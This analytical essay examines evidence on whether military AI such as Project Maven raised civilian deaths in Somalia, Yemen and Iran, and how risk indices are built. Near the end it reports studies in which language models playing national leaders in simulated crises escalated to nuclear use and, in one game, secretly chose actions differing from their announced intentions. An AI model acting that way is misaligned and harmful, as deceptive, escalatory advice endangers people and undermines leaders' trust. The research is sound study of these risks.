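Monitors usually start with a claim, such as a post on a town's Facebook page. Airwars' *Methodology* describes a daily search of local-language news and social media. Researchers archive what they find and give each alleged incident a provisional grade.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | An armed force accepts responsibility |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources, and a likely or confirmed attack nearby that day |
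| Weak | One source, often with names or photographs |
| Contested | More than one force may be responsible |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, another party was probably responsible, or no civilian was harmed |

An incident gets the top grade, "confirmed", only if the military admits to it. An attack with ten witnesses and a video stays at "fair" as long as the military denies it, so the share of confirmed incidents depends partly on how candid the military is.

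Sources often disagree about how many people died, so Airwars gives a minimum and a maximum. The Yemen Data Project's *Methodology* requires researchers to record only the lowest reported toll, unless a human rights group has verified a figure on the ground. This guards against inflated claims, but the lowest of five reports will tend to be lower than the lowest of two, so a strike could look less deadly simply because more outlets covered it.

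### Six deaths or 170

US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations in Somalia, accepts that it has killed six civilians there. Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's summary of an investigation by The Guardian. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page based on 99 alleged incidents, gives a range of 91 to 167, the low end of which is still about 15 times the official number.

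Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. The Guardian concluded from video, witness accounts and X-rays of children with shrapnel wounds that American strikes on the southern town of Jamaame on 15 November 2025 had killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that AFRICOM confirmed strikes in the area on 14 and 15 November but did not accept that they caused the deaths. AFRICOM said the evidence fell short of a "preponderance", which means that a claim is more likely true than not. It did not specify whether it had interviewed survivors, relatives or hospital staff. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 civilian deaths around Jamaame, but dated them to 16 to 18 November and did not separate air strikes from ground fighting.

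Such a standard can lower the official total even if officials judge every case fairly. Suppose ten reports each describe one death, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being true. About four people have probably died. The military would accept none of the reports, while a monitor's maximum count would be ten.

The official total also changes slowly. The Intercept (2020) reported that AFRICOM had admitted only two deaths, of a woman and a child near El Buur in April 2018. In its report on civilian harm in 2025, the Pentagon accepted another Somali death from 2018 and had three assessments pending, according to Responsible Statecraft. The official figure for a recent year may therefore stay incomplete for many years. AFRICOM also stopped sharing casualty estimates and harm assessments with the public in 2025, according to From the Trenches World Report's *US Launches More Airstrikes in Somalia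 as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing Campaign*.

A before-and-after comparison can still be valid despite an undercount if monitors miss the same share of deaths in both periods. If they find half of all deaths before and half after, for example, the ratio will still be correct. The comparison fails if monitoring improves or deteriorates at about the time the software is introduced.

### Maven's arrival in Somalia

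*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published on 18 November, compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. Katrina Manson had reported that Maven arrived that month at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Maven was then mainly a computer vision system, which its developers had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

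The first two rows of the table are Airwars' figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
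| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 or more |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

The change in the death rate rests on few cases. About nine of 64 strikes harmed civilians before AI was introduced, and about 31 of 153 did afterward. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap of that size would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The strikes that harmed civilians killed between two and three people on average in both periods, so if anything got worse, it was how often strikes harmed civilians.

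*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the study in The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi does not make the stronger claim that Maven raised harm, though many readers will take that from the headline. He writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

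The rise in the share of harmful strikes recorded by Airwars, from 14 to 20 per cent, is evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes so much safer that the share would fall whatever else changed. It does not show that Maven caused the increase. Other changes could have doubled the share to 28 per cent, for example, and Maven could have then reduced it to 20.

### Looser rules and more strikes

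Shabibi also names other factors, each of which could have raised the death toll even without Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also increased its use of private contractors.

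The rules had begun to change even earlier. According to The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military, the Obama administration broadened its authority for strikes in Somalia in 2016 to protect American and African troops, so the "before" period covers at least two sets of rules. The War Horse, which also uses Airwars' data, reports 19 strikes in 2016. If Shabibi counted strikes in the same way, around 45 of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place in 2017. The yearly rate would have more than doubled before Maven was introduced, then risen again to about 76 a year. Because strikes may already have been increasing, the later rise is weak evidence that Maven led to more of them.

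Later years provide a rougher test. According to Al Jazeera's summary, American forces carried out 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden, and 190 in roughly the first year and a half of Trump's second term. The US military kept Maven throughout, and the number of strikes followed the president's policy much more closely than the availability of software.

The looser rules are a possible confounder, meaning that they changed alongside AI and could themselves explain the outcome. The increase in strikes is harder to classify, because one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets, faster, and some of the additional strikes may be an effect of the software. Analysts therefore shouldn't simply remove the increase from the comparison. Looking only at deaths per strike misses any harm that AI does by making more strikes possible, but looking only at total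 deaths blames AI for strikes that the president would have ordered anyway. Analysts need both figures and an estimate of how many strikes the military would have carried out without Maven, which nobody has.

The monitoring also changed. Much of Airwars' information on Somali strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The second year of the "after" period therefore falls largely under a new monitor, which may have counted more or fewer deaths than the old one would have. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, warns that careless use of Airwars' Somali data can lead to "misplaced conclusions" about whether American strikes are escalating, because the data include covert strikes that are only alleged.

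Somalia may also be an unusual place to judge the software. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. If the Pentagon tried out immature software where it thought mistakes mattered least, the results may be a poor guide to a newer version in a more closely watched war.

### Two campaigns in Yemen

The change in Yemen was much larger. The United States, with Britain's help, bombed the Houthis from January 2024 to January 2025 in Operation Poseidon Archer. It bombed them again from 15 March to 6 May 2025 in Operation Rough Rider. The Yemen Data Project counts 21 civilians killed in the earlier campaign and at least 238 in the later one. It recorded 339 American strikes in 2025, which comes to 0.70 civilian deaths per strike.

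In a speech reported in Yemen Monitor's *Houthi Leader Claims 106 Killed, 314 Injured in US Airstrikes in 2024*, the Houthi leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, claimed 931 raids and 106 deaths in 2024, or 0.11 deaths per raid. Dividing the 21 deaths for the earlier campaign by his 931 raids gives a misleading rate of 0.02, because the two numbers come from different counts. That rate would make the later campaign 31 times as deadly per strike.

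The Yemen Data Project states that the 2025 campaign's 339 strikes exceeded the total for Poseidon Archer, the earlier campaign. Poseidon Archer therefore had at most 338 strikes and at least 0.06 deaths per strike. Based on a single monitor's figures for both campaigns, the 2025 campaign was at most about 11 times as deadly per strike.

Even that comparison depends on how a strike is defined. For the US-led campaign of 2024, the Yemen Data Project counts everything that hits one location within about an hour as a single strike, including missiles fired from ships. If it used the same rule in 2025, the two counts are consistent, but one "strike" can still be a single missile or a long bombardment. The project's records for the first four years of the earlier Saudi-led air war imply between 19,511 and 45,563 individual air strikes. If American aircraft dropped more bombs on each site in 2025,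 deaths per strike would rise even if each bomb were no more dangerous.

Other sources counted Rough Rider in different units and got very different rates. The ACLED figures below come from Yeni Yemen's *International Report*, and the official number of strikes comes from The Media Line's *Trump’s Yemen Campaign Targets Houthis as Civilian Casualties Mount*.

| Source | Strikes | Civilians killed | Killed per strike |
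|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen Data Project | 339 | At least 238 | 0.70 |
| ACLED | 461 | 131 | 0.28 |
| US military | More than 800 by late April | 153 | Less than 0.19 |

Airwars' death toll is close to the Yemen Data Project's. Middle East Eye reports that Airwars documented at least 224 civilians killed in the 2025 campaign, compared with 258 in all American attacks in Yemen from 2002 until the campaign began. The Guardian links the 224 deaths to 33 strikes, an average of almost seven deaths per strike. Every other source counts hundreds of strikes, so these 33 are presumably the ones that harmed civilians.

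A few strikes caused most of the civilian deaths, which the average does not show. In April 2025, American forces hit the fuel port of Ras Isa and killed 84 civilians, by the Yemen Data Project's count. That strike accounts for 35 per cent of the campaign's civilian deaths, and without it the rate falls from 0.70 to 0.46 civilian deaths per strike. UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America* describes a second mass-casualty attack on a migrant detention centre soon afterwards. The Houthis said it killed 68 people, according to a news report shared by the Yemen Data Project (2025). If the project's total includes all 68, the remaining 337 strikes killed 86 civilians, or 0.26 per strike. That is at most about four times the rate of the earlier campaign.

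Removing the two worst of the 339 strikes lowers the ratio from 11 to four, so the average is too unstable to measure a modest effect of software. Those strikes still matter, because an assessment of targeting should examine decisions like bombing a working fuel port.

The number of civilian casualties per strike also changed within the campaign. From 15 March to 7 April, the Yemen Data Project recorded 142 civilians killed or injured in 131 strikes, or 1.1 per strike. The remaining 208 strikes killed or injured 563, or 2.7 per strike. The command and the enemy were the same throughout, and the software presumably changed little.

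The most serious problem is that US Central Command ran both campaigns and was already using Maven in 2024, so AI was not introduced between them. The choice of targets clearly changed. Poseidon Archer targeted weapons and military sites, while UCDP describes Rough Rider as an attempt to eliminate the Houthi leadership and organisation. ACLED (2025) observed in the first days of Rough Rider that strikes had moved into urban areas, including a neighbourhood north of Sanaa, and had become more lethal. Yemen therefore provides no before-and-after test of AI, but it does show how much policy can change the death toll while the software stays roughly the same. Any effect of AI in Somalia has to be separated from the effects of similar policy changes.

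Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review of 884 operations in Airwars' data that also linked the civilian toll to policy, specifically the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. The review found 2.3 civilians killed for every combatant in the first months of Trump's second term. ACLED's figures for Rough Rider, 131 civilians and 384 fighters, give about one civilian for every three combatants. The ratios probably differ because Airwars mainly records incidents with reported civilian harm, so its data omits most strikes that killed only fighters.

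Official figures for Yemen have moved towards the independent ones. The United States at first acknowledged no civilian deaths in Rough Rider but has since accepted 153 killed and 243 injured, with 15 assessments still pending when the Pentagon reported. The Costs of War Project at Brown University, which drew on site visits by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights, counts 208 killed and 341 injured. For the earlier period it counts five deaths. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Pentagon has not publicly acknowledged any civilian deaths from the 2024 attacks.

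### Barisha and Minab

A single case can sometimes show whether an attack would have happened without the software, which totals cannot show. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. According to Manson's book, as Shabibi recounts it, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm and both friends died.

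This is much stronger evidence than the al-Qaim case, where nobody could link the software to the strike. If the account is right, the helicopters would probably not have attacked the vehicle without Maven. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so the detection would have counted as a success in a test of its accuracy. If the men inside were civilians, a person misidentified them. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

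On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the toll as more than 150, and News Arena India gives it as up to 168. The school stood on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, said that the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had built up over decades. Military lawyers review that list, and they would have removed the school if anyone had identified it.

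There were several chances to catch the outdated record. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Analysts either missed this information or never added it to the database. People would also have checked the target in the last 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If something had looked wrong, they could have requested a computer vision comparison of old and new images of the site. It is unclear whether anyone did. Reviewers who saw only the current image and the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt either.

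Albergotti concludes that people were to blame and that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. The first claim is well supported, although most of the sources are anonymous and some may have an interest in defending the software. The second claim is a prediction about a check that may never have happened. A program can find a new wall only if somebody runs it on the right pair of images, and it helps only if the result reaches the person approving the strike.

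AI may have contributed even if people were to blame. RUSI's analysts also blamed old data, but they thought AI tools had almost certainly played some role. Even if software didn't help put the compound on the list, it could have helped staff attack it sooner.

A faster system repeats old errors more often before planners can learn from them. Suppose one record in 500 is dangerously out of date, and planners take two days to learn of a wrongful strike and recheck the list. At 100 strikes a day, they will attack 200 targets in that time and make 0.4 such errors on average. At 1,000 a day, they will attack 2,000 targets and make four such errors, even though the records and reviewers are equally good. Albergotti accepts a version of this point, writing that automation could in the worst case make deadly errors at scale.

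A slower campaign might have prevented more than 150 deaths at Minab if planners had used an extra week to update the list, but it would only have delayed the strike on the compound if they had relied on the same record. In March, over 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to ask how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

### The case that AI makes strikes more precise

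Supporters of the software point out that people make many of these mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out how each led to civilian harm. It gives the example of a pilot who matched information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked a location where there were civilians and friendly forces. Software that tracked both locations might have warned the pilot.

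Examining strikes that went wrong without the software is a sensible way to find out where AI could help, and it is better than assuming that any new tool will reduce errors. But it cannot show how many of the errors in those strikes the software would have caught in practice, or how many new ones it would have introduced. At Barisha, for instance, the software found a vehicle that people would have left alone.

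Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but its quoted reply included no figures on civilian harm. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Car companies can divide crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers on similar roads. For military AI, the public has no count of strikes that used the software and no matching set of strikes made without it.

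Better precision could also lead to more harm if commanders use it to accept riskier targets. An officer who would refuse to bomb a house in a crowded street if there were a 10 per cent chance of hitting the wrong house might agree if the chance were 2 per cent. If that happens often enough, deaths per strike could stay the same or rise even though each strike is more accurate. A study therefore has to record what kind of targets the military attacked as well as how many people died.

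### A study that could isolate AI's effect

The best available design, which economists call difference-in-differences, would compare similar units with and without the software, before and after some of them received it. It subtracts the change in units without the software from the change in units with it. The figures below are invented.

| Strikes that harm civilians, per 100 | Before | After | Change |
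|---|---|---|---|
| Units that received the software | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Similar units without it | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Estimated effect of the software | | | +2 |

Judging by the other units, four of the six additional harmful strikes would probably have happened without the software, perhaps because a president had loosened the rules for everyone. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all six to the software.

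The method assumes that, without the software, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the two groups changed by similar amounts over several earlier years. The assumption would fail if the military gave the software first to units with the hardest missions or, as Carroll's remark about Somalia suggests, to places where it worried less about mistakes. Armies rarely equip every unit on the same day, so they could solve this problem by drawing lots to decide which units get the software first.

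This design is poorly suited to studying the arrival of Maven in 2017. By Manson's account, the software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month, so none of these countries can serve as a comparison case without the software. Researchers would need units within one of those wars that received it later, or another country where the rules changed at the same time but the software did not arrive.

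The study would also need many strikes. Suppose 20 per cent of strikes harm civilians without the software and 15 per cent do with it. Even a simple comparison of two groups would need about 900 strikes in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a difference-in-differences study would need more. Airwars counted 217 strikes in Somalia over the full four years. A war like the one in Iran, with more than 13,000 targets struck in six weeks, would be large enough, provided that some units worked without the software.

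For each strike, researchers would need to know the unit, date, place, rules in force, type of target, number of people living nearby and number of munitions used. They would also need to know which software functions staff used, since a program that ranks targets may have a different effect from one that finds them. Finally, they would need a list of the targets staff considered and rejected. Without that list, they could not tell whether the software changed how carefully people attacked or which targets they chose.

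Investigators should then assess the harm from each strike without knowing whether AI was involved, because reporters may look harder at a strike once they hear that an algorithm proposed it. Site visits to a random sample of strikes, including ones with no allegations, would show how many deaths the usual sources miss.

The military holds most of this information, but judging by Central Command's answer to Airwars about al-Rawi's death, it may not have a record of which strikes used AI. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the imagery, may have part of that record. It uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If staff copied that label into the file for each strike, the Pentagon could at least separate the strikes that relied on these products from those that did not.

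## Combining indicators into an estimate of risk

Until someone runs such a study, an overall estimate of the risk from military AI has to combine incomplete evidence about weapons, human review, civilian harm and exposure. Experts mostly combine it by judgement. A formula can show where they use judgement, but someone still has to choose the values that go into it. Accidents that start or widen a war between states are the hardest to estimate, because there are almost no cases to count.

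### How experts reach overall judgements

The most explicit method comes from Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which the journal *Digital Society* published in 2025. They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and divide a risk into four parts:

- **Hazard** is whatever could do the damage. It depends on the weapon's autonomy, payload and range, and on flaws in its software.
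- **Exposure** is who and what the weapon can reach, such as civilians, troops, power plants or groundwater. This is a different meaning from the number of strikes or conflicts used as a denominator.
- **Vulnerability** is what makes those people and things easier to harm. Civilians may be unable to leave, for example, or operators may lack training.
- **Response** is whatever reduces the risk, such as a remote off switch, limits on where the weapon can operate, or outside audits.

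An assessor then rates how severe and how likely the harm would be, and looks up the result in a matrix. This matrix is a hypothetical example from the paper.

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
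| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The result depends heavily on whether the likelihood is for a single attack or a whole campaign. Suppose a weapon makes a serious error in one attack out of 1,000. For a single attack, the likelihood is 0.001 and the matrix rates the risk as negligible. Over a campaign of 1,000 attacks, the chance of at least one such error is 63 per cent, and the matrix rates the risk as extreme. The matrix also works badly for rare disasters, since it would rate a 10 per cent chance of a major war as a low risk.

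Blanchard and colleagues accept that such matrices have critics and that two regulators could rate similar weapons differently. They suggest also recording the strength of the evidence. An error judged unlikely on weak evidence might then get the same rating as one judged more likely on strong evidence. This would suit military AI because most of the evidence about it is weak.

Blanchard and colleagues use a formula from legal theory to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its numerator is how much the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinguishing civilians from fighters, multiplied by the value of that principle. Its denominator is the benefit of using the weapon multiplied by the value of the interest it serves. For example, if the two values are equal, interference of 4 and a benefit of 2 give a ratio of 2, which favours protecting the principle. A panel that put the benefit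 at 8 would get 0.5, which favours using the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues don't assign any numbers, because states have not agreed on risk levels and the numbers could look arbitrary. Their method organises expert judgement but does not yet produce an estimate.

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a Global Challenges Foundation report, relies more openly on judgement. She argues that AI shortens the time for decisions, that commanders may rely on its recommendations instead of waiting for detailed analysis, and that opponents could then misread each other. She considers the use of AI in nuclear command and early warning the most serious long-term danger. Part of her argument is observable, since several countries already use decision-support systems in military operations. The rest is reasoning about how machine learning fails and how leaders behave under pressure, with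 no count of accidents or near misses. The argument is plausible, but it gives no way to tell whether the danger grew between 2025 and 2026. Garcia notes that there is no universally accepted risk framework for military AI.

SIPRI's description of AI-assisted targeting as "routinely used" is also a judgement rather than a count. The same sentence covers precision weapons, drone swarms and cyber operations, which are easier to document. A commentary on the yearbook in Small Wars Journal names Gaza and Ukraine as places where AI is used in targeting decisions. Those two wars account for about 4 per cent of the places where SIPRI found armed conflict in 2025 but 40 per cent of its estimated deaths, so "routinely" describes the deadliest wars better than it describes armed conflicts in general.

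Compiling figures can also strip them of their original qualifications. IT Brief UK describes a conflict index that gives the time for human review in Gaza as about 20 seconds per strike. That figure comes from one officer's account of a single check on alleged junior militants. The index also lists targeting cycles of about a day in the 1990s and as little as five seconds now, comparing a typical time with a best case.

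### Adding indicators into an index

A composite index combines several indicators into one number. The analyst puts each indicator on a common scale, usually from 0 to 1, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted scores.

Analysts commonly scale an indicator by subtracting the lowest value in the group from each value and dividing the result by the range. If drone attacks per war run from 0 to 1,000, a war with 500 scores 0.5. If the analyst then adds a war with 10,000 attacks, the first war's score falls to 0.05, although nothing about that war has changed.

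The weights given to the indicators can matter just as much. In this invented example, conflict A has widespread AI use but fairly careful review, while conflict B has less AI use, weaker review and more harm to civilians, so the weights can determine which conflict is rated riskier.

| | Deployment | Weak review | Harm | Index with equal weights | Index with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
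| Conflict A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Conflict B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

B looks more dangerous when the three indicators have equal weight, but A does when deployment counts for more than about 41 per cent and the other two share the rest equally. Two analysts who gave deployment 40 and 45 per cent would therefore publish opposite rankings from the same data.

Researchers could estimate the weights if they had data on many wars and a reliable measure of the harm that AI caused. They could then calculate how much harm tends to rise when deployment increases or review weakens. The comparison of strikes in Somalia showed that they are far from having such a measure, so for now the weights are based on opinion.

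It is also awkward to add harm to deployment and weak review, which are possible causes of harm and are supposed to predict it. If artillery killed most of the civilians in B, B's harm score of 0.8 would raise an index of AI risk for reasons unrelated to AI.

Secrecy can also make an army look safer than it is. If nobody knows how carefully B's army reviews targets and the analyst enters 0 for the missing score, B's equal-weight index falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Entering 0 and then 1 shows that the index could lie anywhere from 0.40 to 0.73. A's 0.53 falls inside that range, so the analyst could not rank A and B from these data.

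Publishing the separate scores avoids most of these problems. Some rankings are the same whatever the weights. A conflict that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 would be higher than B on every indicator, so it would rank above B under any positive weights. When each conflict is higher on some indicators and lower on others, as with A and B, a policymaker learns more from the separate scores than from the total. Policymakers need to look more closely at what the weapons can do in A and at how people approve attacks in B.

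### When nothing has happened yet

If there are no confirmed cases of AI starting a war by accident, an index cannot include a count of them, but a record of zero events still gives some information about the risk. Under the statistical "rule of three", if an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its chance per trial is about 3/n.

The rule gives the highest chance of an event per trial that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. If the chance per trial is p, the chance of no event in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without an accident, the upper bound is about 3 per cent, though the true rate could be far lower.

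In about 80 years of nuclear weapons, no state has used one in a crisis between great powers. Treating each year as a trial gives an upper bound of 3.75 per cent on the yearly chance of such use. At that rate, nuclear use would be more likely than not within 20 years, so even this long record doesn't rule out a serious danger.

There are far fewer years of data on military AI. If the relevant software had been in use for three years without starting a war, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 100 per cent a year. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact formula still gives 63 per cent. Counting each drone flight as a trial would give a tiny bound, because there are millions of flights. But most take place in wars that have already begun, so they provide little evidence about the risk of war at a tense border between states at peace.

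Years and wars are not independent trials either. The same governments, commanders and weapons recur, and one war can set off another, as the war in Gaza helped to bring Israel and Iran into direct combat. If 80 years provide only as much information as ten independent trials, the upper bound rises to about 26 per cent per trial. Shared software can make the problem worse. A hidden flaw in a program installed on 1,000 patrol drones may affect all of them in the same situation, so 1,000 patrols without an incident may provide little more evidence than a single test.

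The chance per trial also has to stay the same, but armies change their software and their rules. A clean record from years when people made every decision is weak evidence about a system that makes some of them. There may also be survivorship bias. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use, so the restraint they observe may be more fragile than it looks.

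### Stand-ins for escalation

The number of conflicts between states is one possible stand-in. SIPRI says it rose from three to six in 2025. It indicates how often two states' armed forces are in contact, and so how many chances there are for an error to escalate the conflict. The count includes no information about AI, and it leaves out tense borders where fighting hasn't started.

Past failures of automated air defence come closer to showing how military AI could cause harm. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had wrongly reported an incoming missile, whereas in the *Vincennes* case the crew made the error.

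These cases show much less about escalation. The aircraft that the Patriots hit belonged to the United States and its closest ally, so there was no enemy to retaliate. The *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board, but the United States and Iran did not go to war over it. Estimating the risk of escalation requires two figures, the chance of an accident and the chance that an accident leads to war. A handful of decades-old cases can't provide either figure for today's systems.

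### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate as many crises as they like by asking language models to play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models by having each one play eight countries at once for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly.

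In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this game with a small model, Mistral-7B. The average escalation score was 6.37 under the default settings. When they asked the model to write its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, the score fell to 2.76, a drop of 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its answers also lowered the score. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

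The experiment is good evidence that the instructions matter, at least for this model, but weaker evidence that they make a model safe. Nuclear actions fell from roughly six across the baseline games to none with the de-escalation prompt. However, only ten games used that prompt, and by the exact version of the rule of three, none in ten is consistent with a chance of nuclear action of up to 26 per cent per game.

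Payne found far more nuclear use. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

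The rules encouraged some of this. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a model that conceded would usually have lost ground. A lead of five points won the game. The rules can't explain everything, though, because models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the scenario may account for part of the difference.

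Payne's game also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and the opponent was not told that the escalation was accidental. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, twice through such an accident. The number of these wars therefore depends partly on a probability that Payne chose.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

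Part of the gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent arises because the first figure is per game and the second is per answer. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, and both players made a choice each turn, so a game involved about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. Differences in rules, scenarios and models would have to explain the rest of the gap.

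The benchmark also tested reliability by putting each escalation question to a model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because the two states have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take that into account.

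A high rate of nuclear recommendations within a game may show that a model understood the rules rather than that it has bad judgement. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium". Only one has nuclear weapons, and launching them is always the best move under the rules. The design is useful for its purpose of testing whether the language of the prompt changes the answer. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

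It is also hard to know what rate to expect from people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Payne cites a 2024 wargame about a US-China crisis, in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. This comparison is more informative than a rate for models alone, though it comes from one scenario and older models.

For a language model to cause a nuclear war, a crisis would have to occur, staff would have to consult the model, it would have to recommend escalation, and leaders would have to follow the advice. Simulations could help estimate the likelihood of at most one of these steps. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models may still influence the reports and options that reach those people, but no simulation measures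 how often that happens.

### Can conflict forecasts supply the exposure?

An estimate of future risk also needs a forecast of how much fighting there will be. The best-known public source is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by PRIO and Uppsala University. PRIO's *VIEWS* page describes monthly forecasts of deaths in state-based conflict up to 36 months ahead.

Late in 2025, VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle-related deaths in Ukraine in 2026, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan, according to PRIO (2025). The system had correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. This record is useful, but many wars continue from one year to the next, so a fair test would compare it with a forecast that repeated the previous year's ten.

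Iran was not among the ten countries with the highest VIEWS forecasts for 2026, although a major war began there in February. Anyone using the list to decide where to watch for AI targeting would have missed one of the year's most important cases. The list shows only average forecasts, so VIEWS may still have given Iran some chance of a major war.

Averages are a poor guide to rare and severe events. Suppose a country has a 95 per cent chance of 100 deaths and a 5 per cent chance of 50,000. The average is 2,595, which is far from either outcome. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* asked researchers to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes because a single figure does not show the small chance of catastrophic escalation. For AI risk, the estimate of that small chance is probably the most valuable part of the forecast.

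The original system, introduced in *ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019), covered state-based conflict, non-state conflict and one-sided violence. The 2026 figures cover only state-based conflict, so the forecast for Sudan would exclude massacres like the one in El Fasher.

VIEWS uses machine learning to make its forecasts. The inputs PRIO lists are past violence, social and economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions, and do not include military AI. If targeting software made a war deadlier, the forecasts would reflect this only after the deaths had been recorded.

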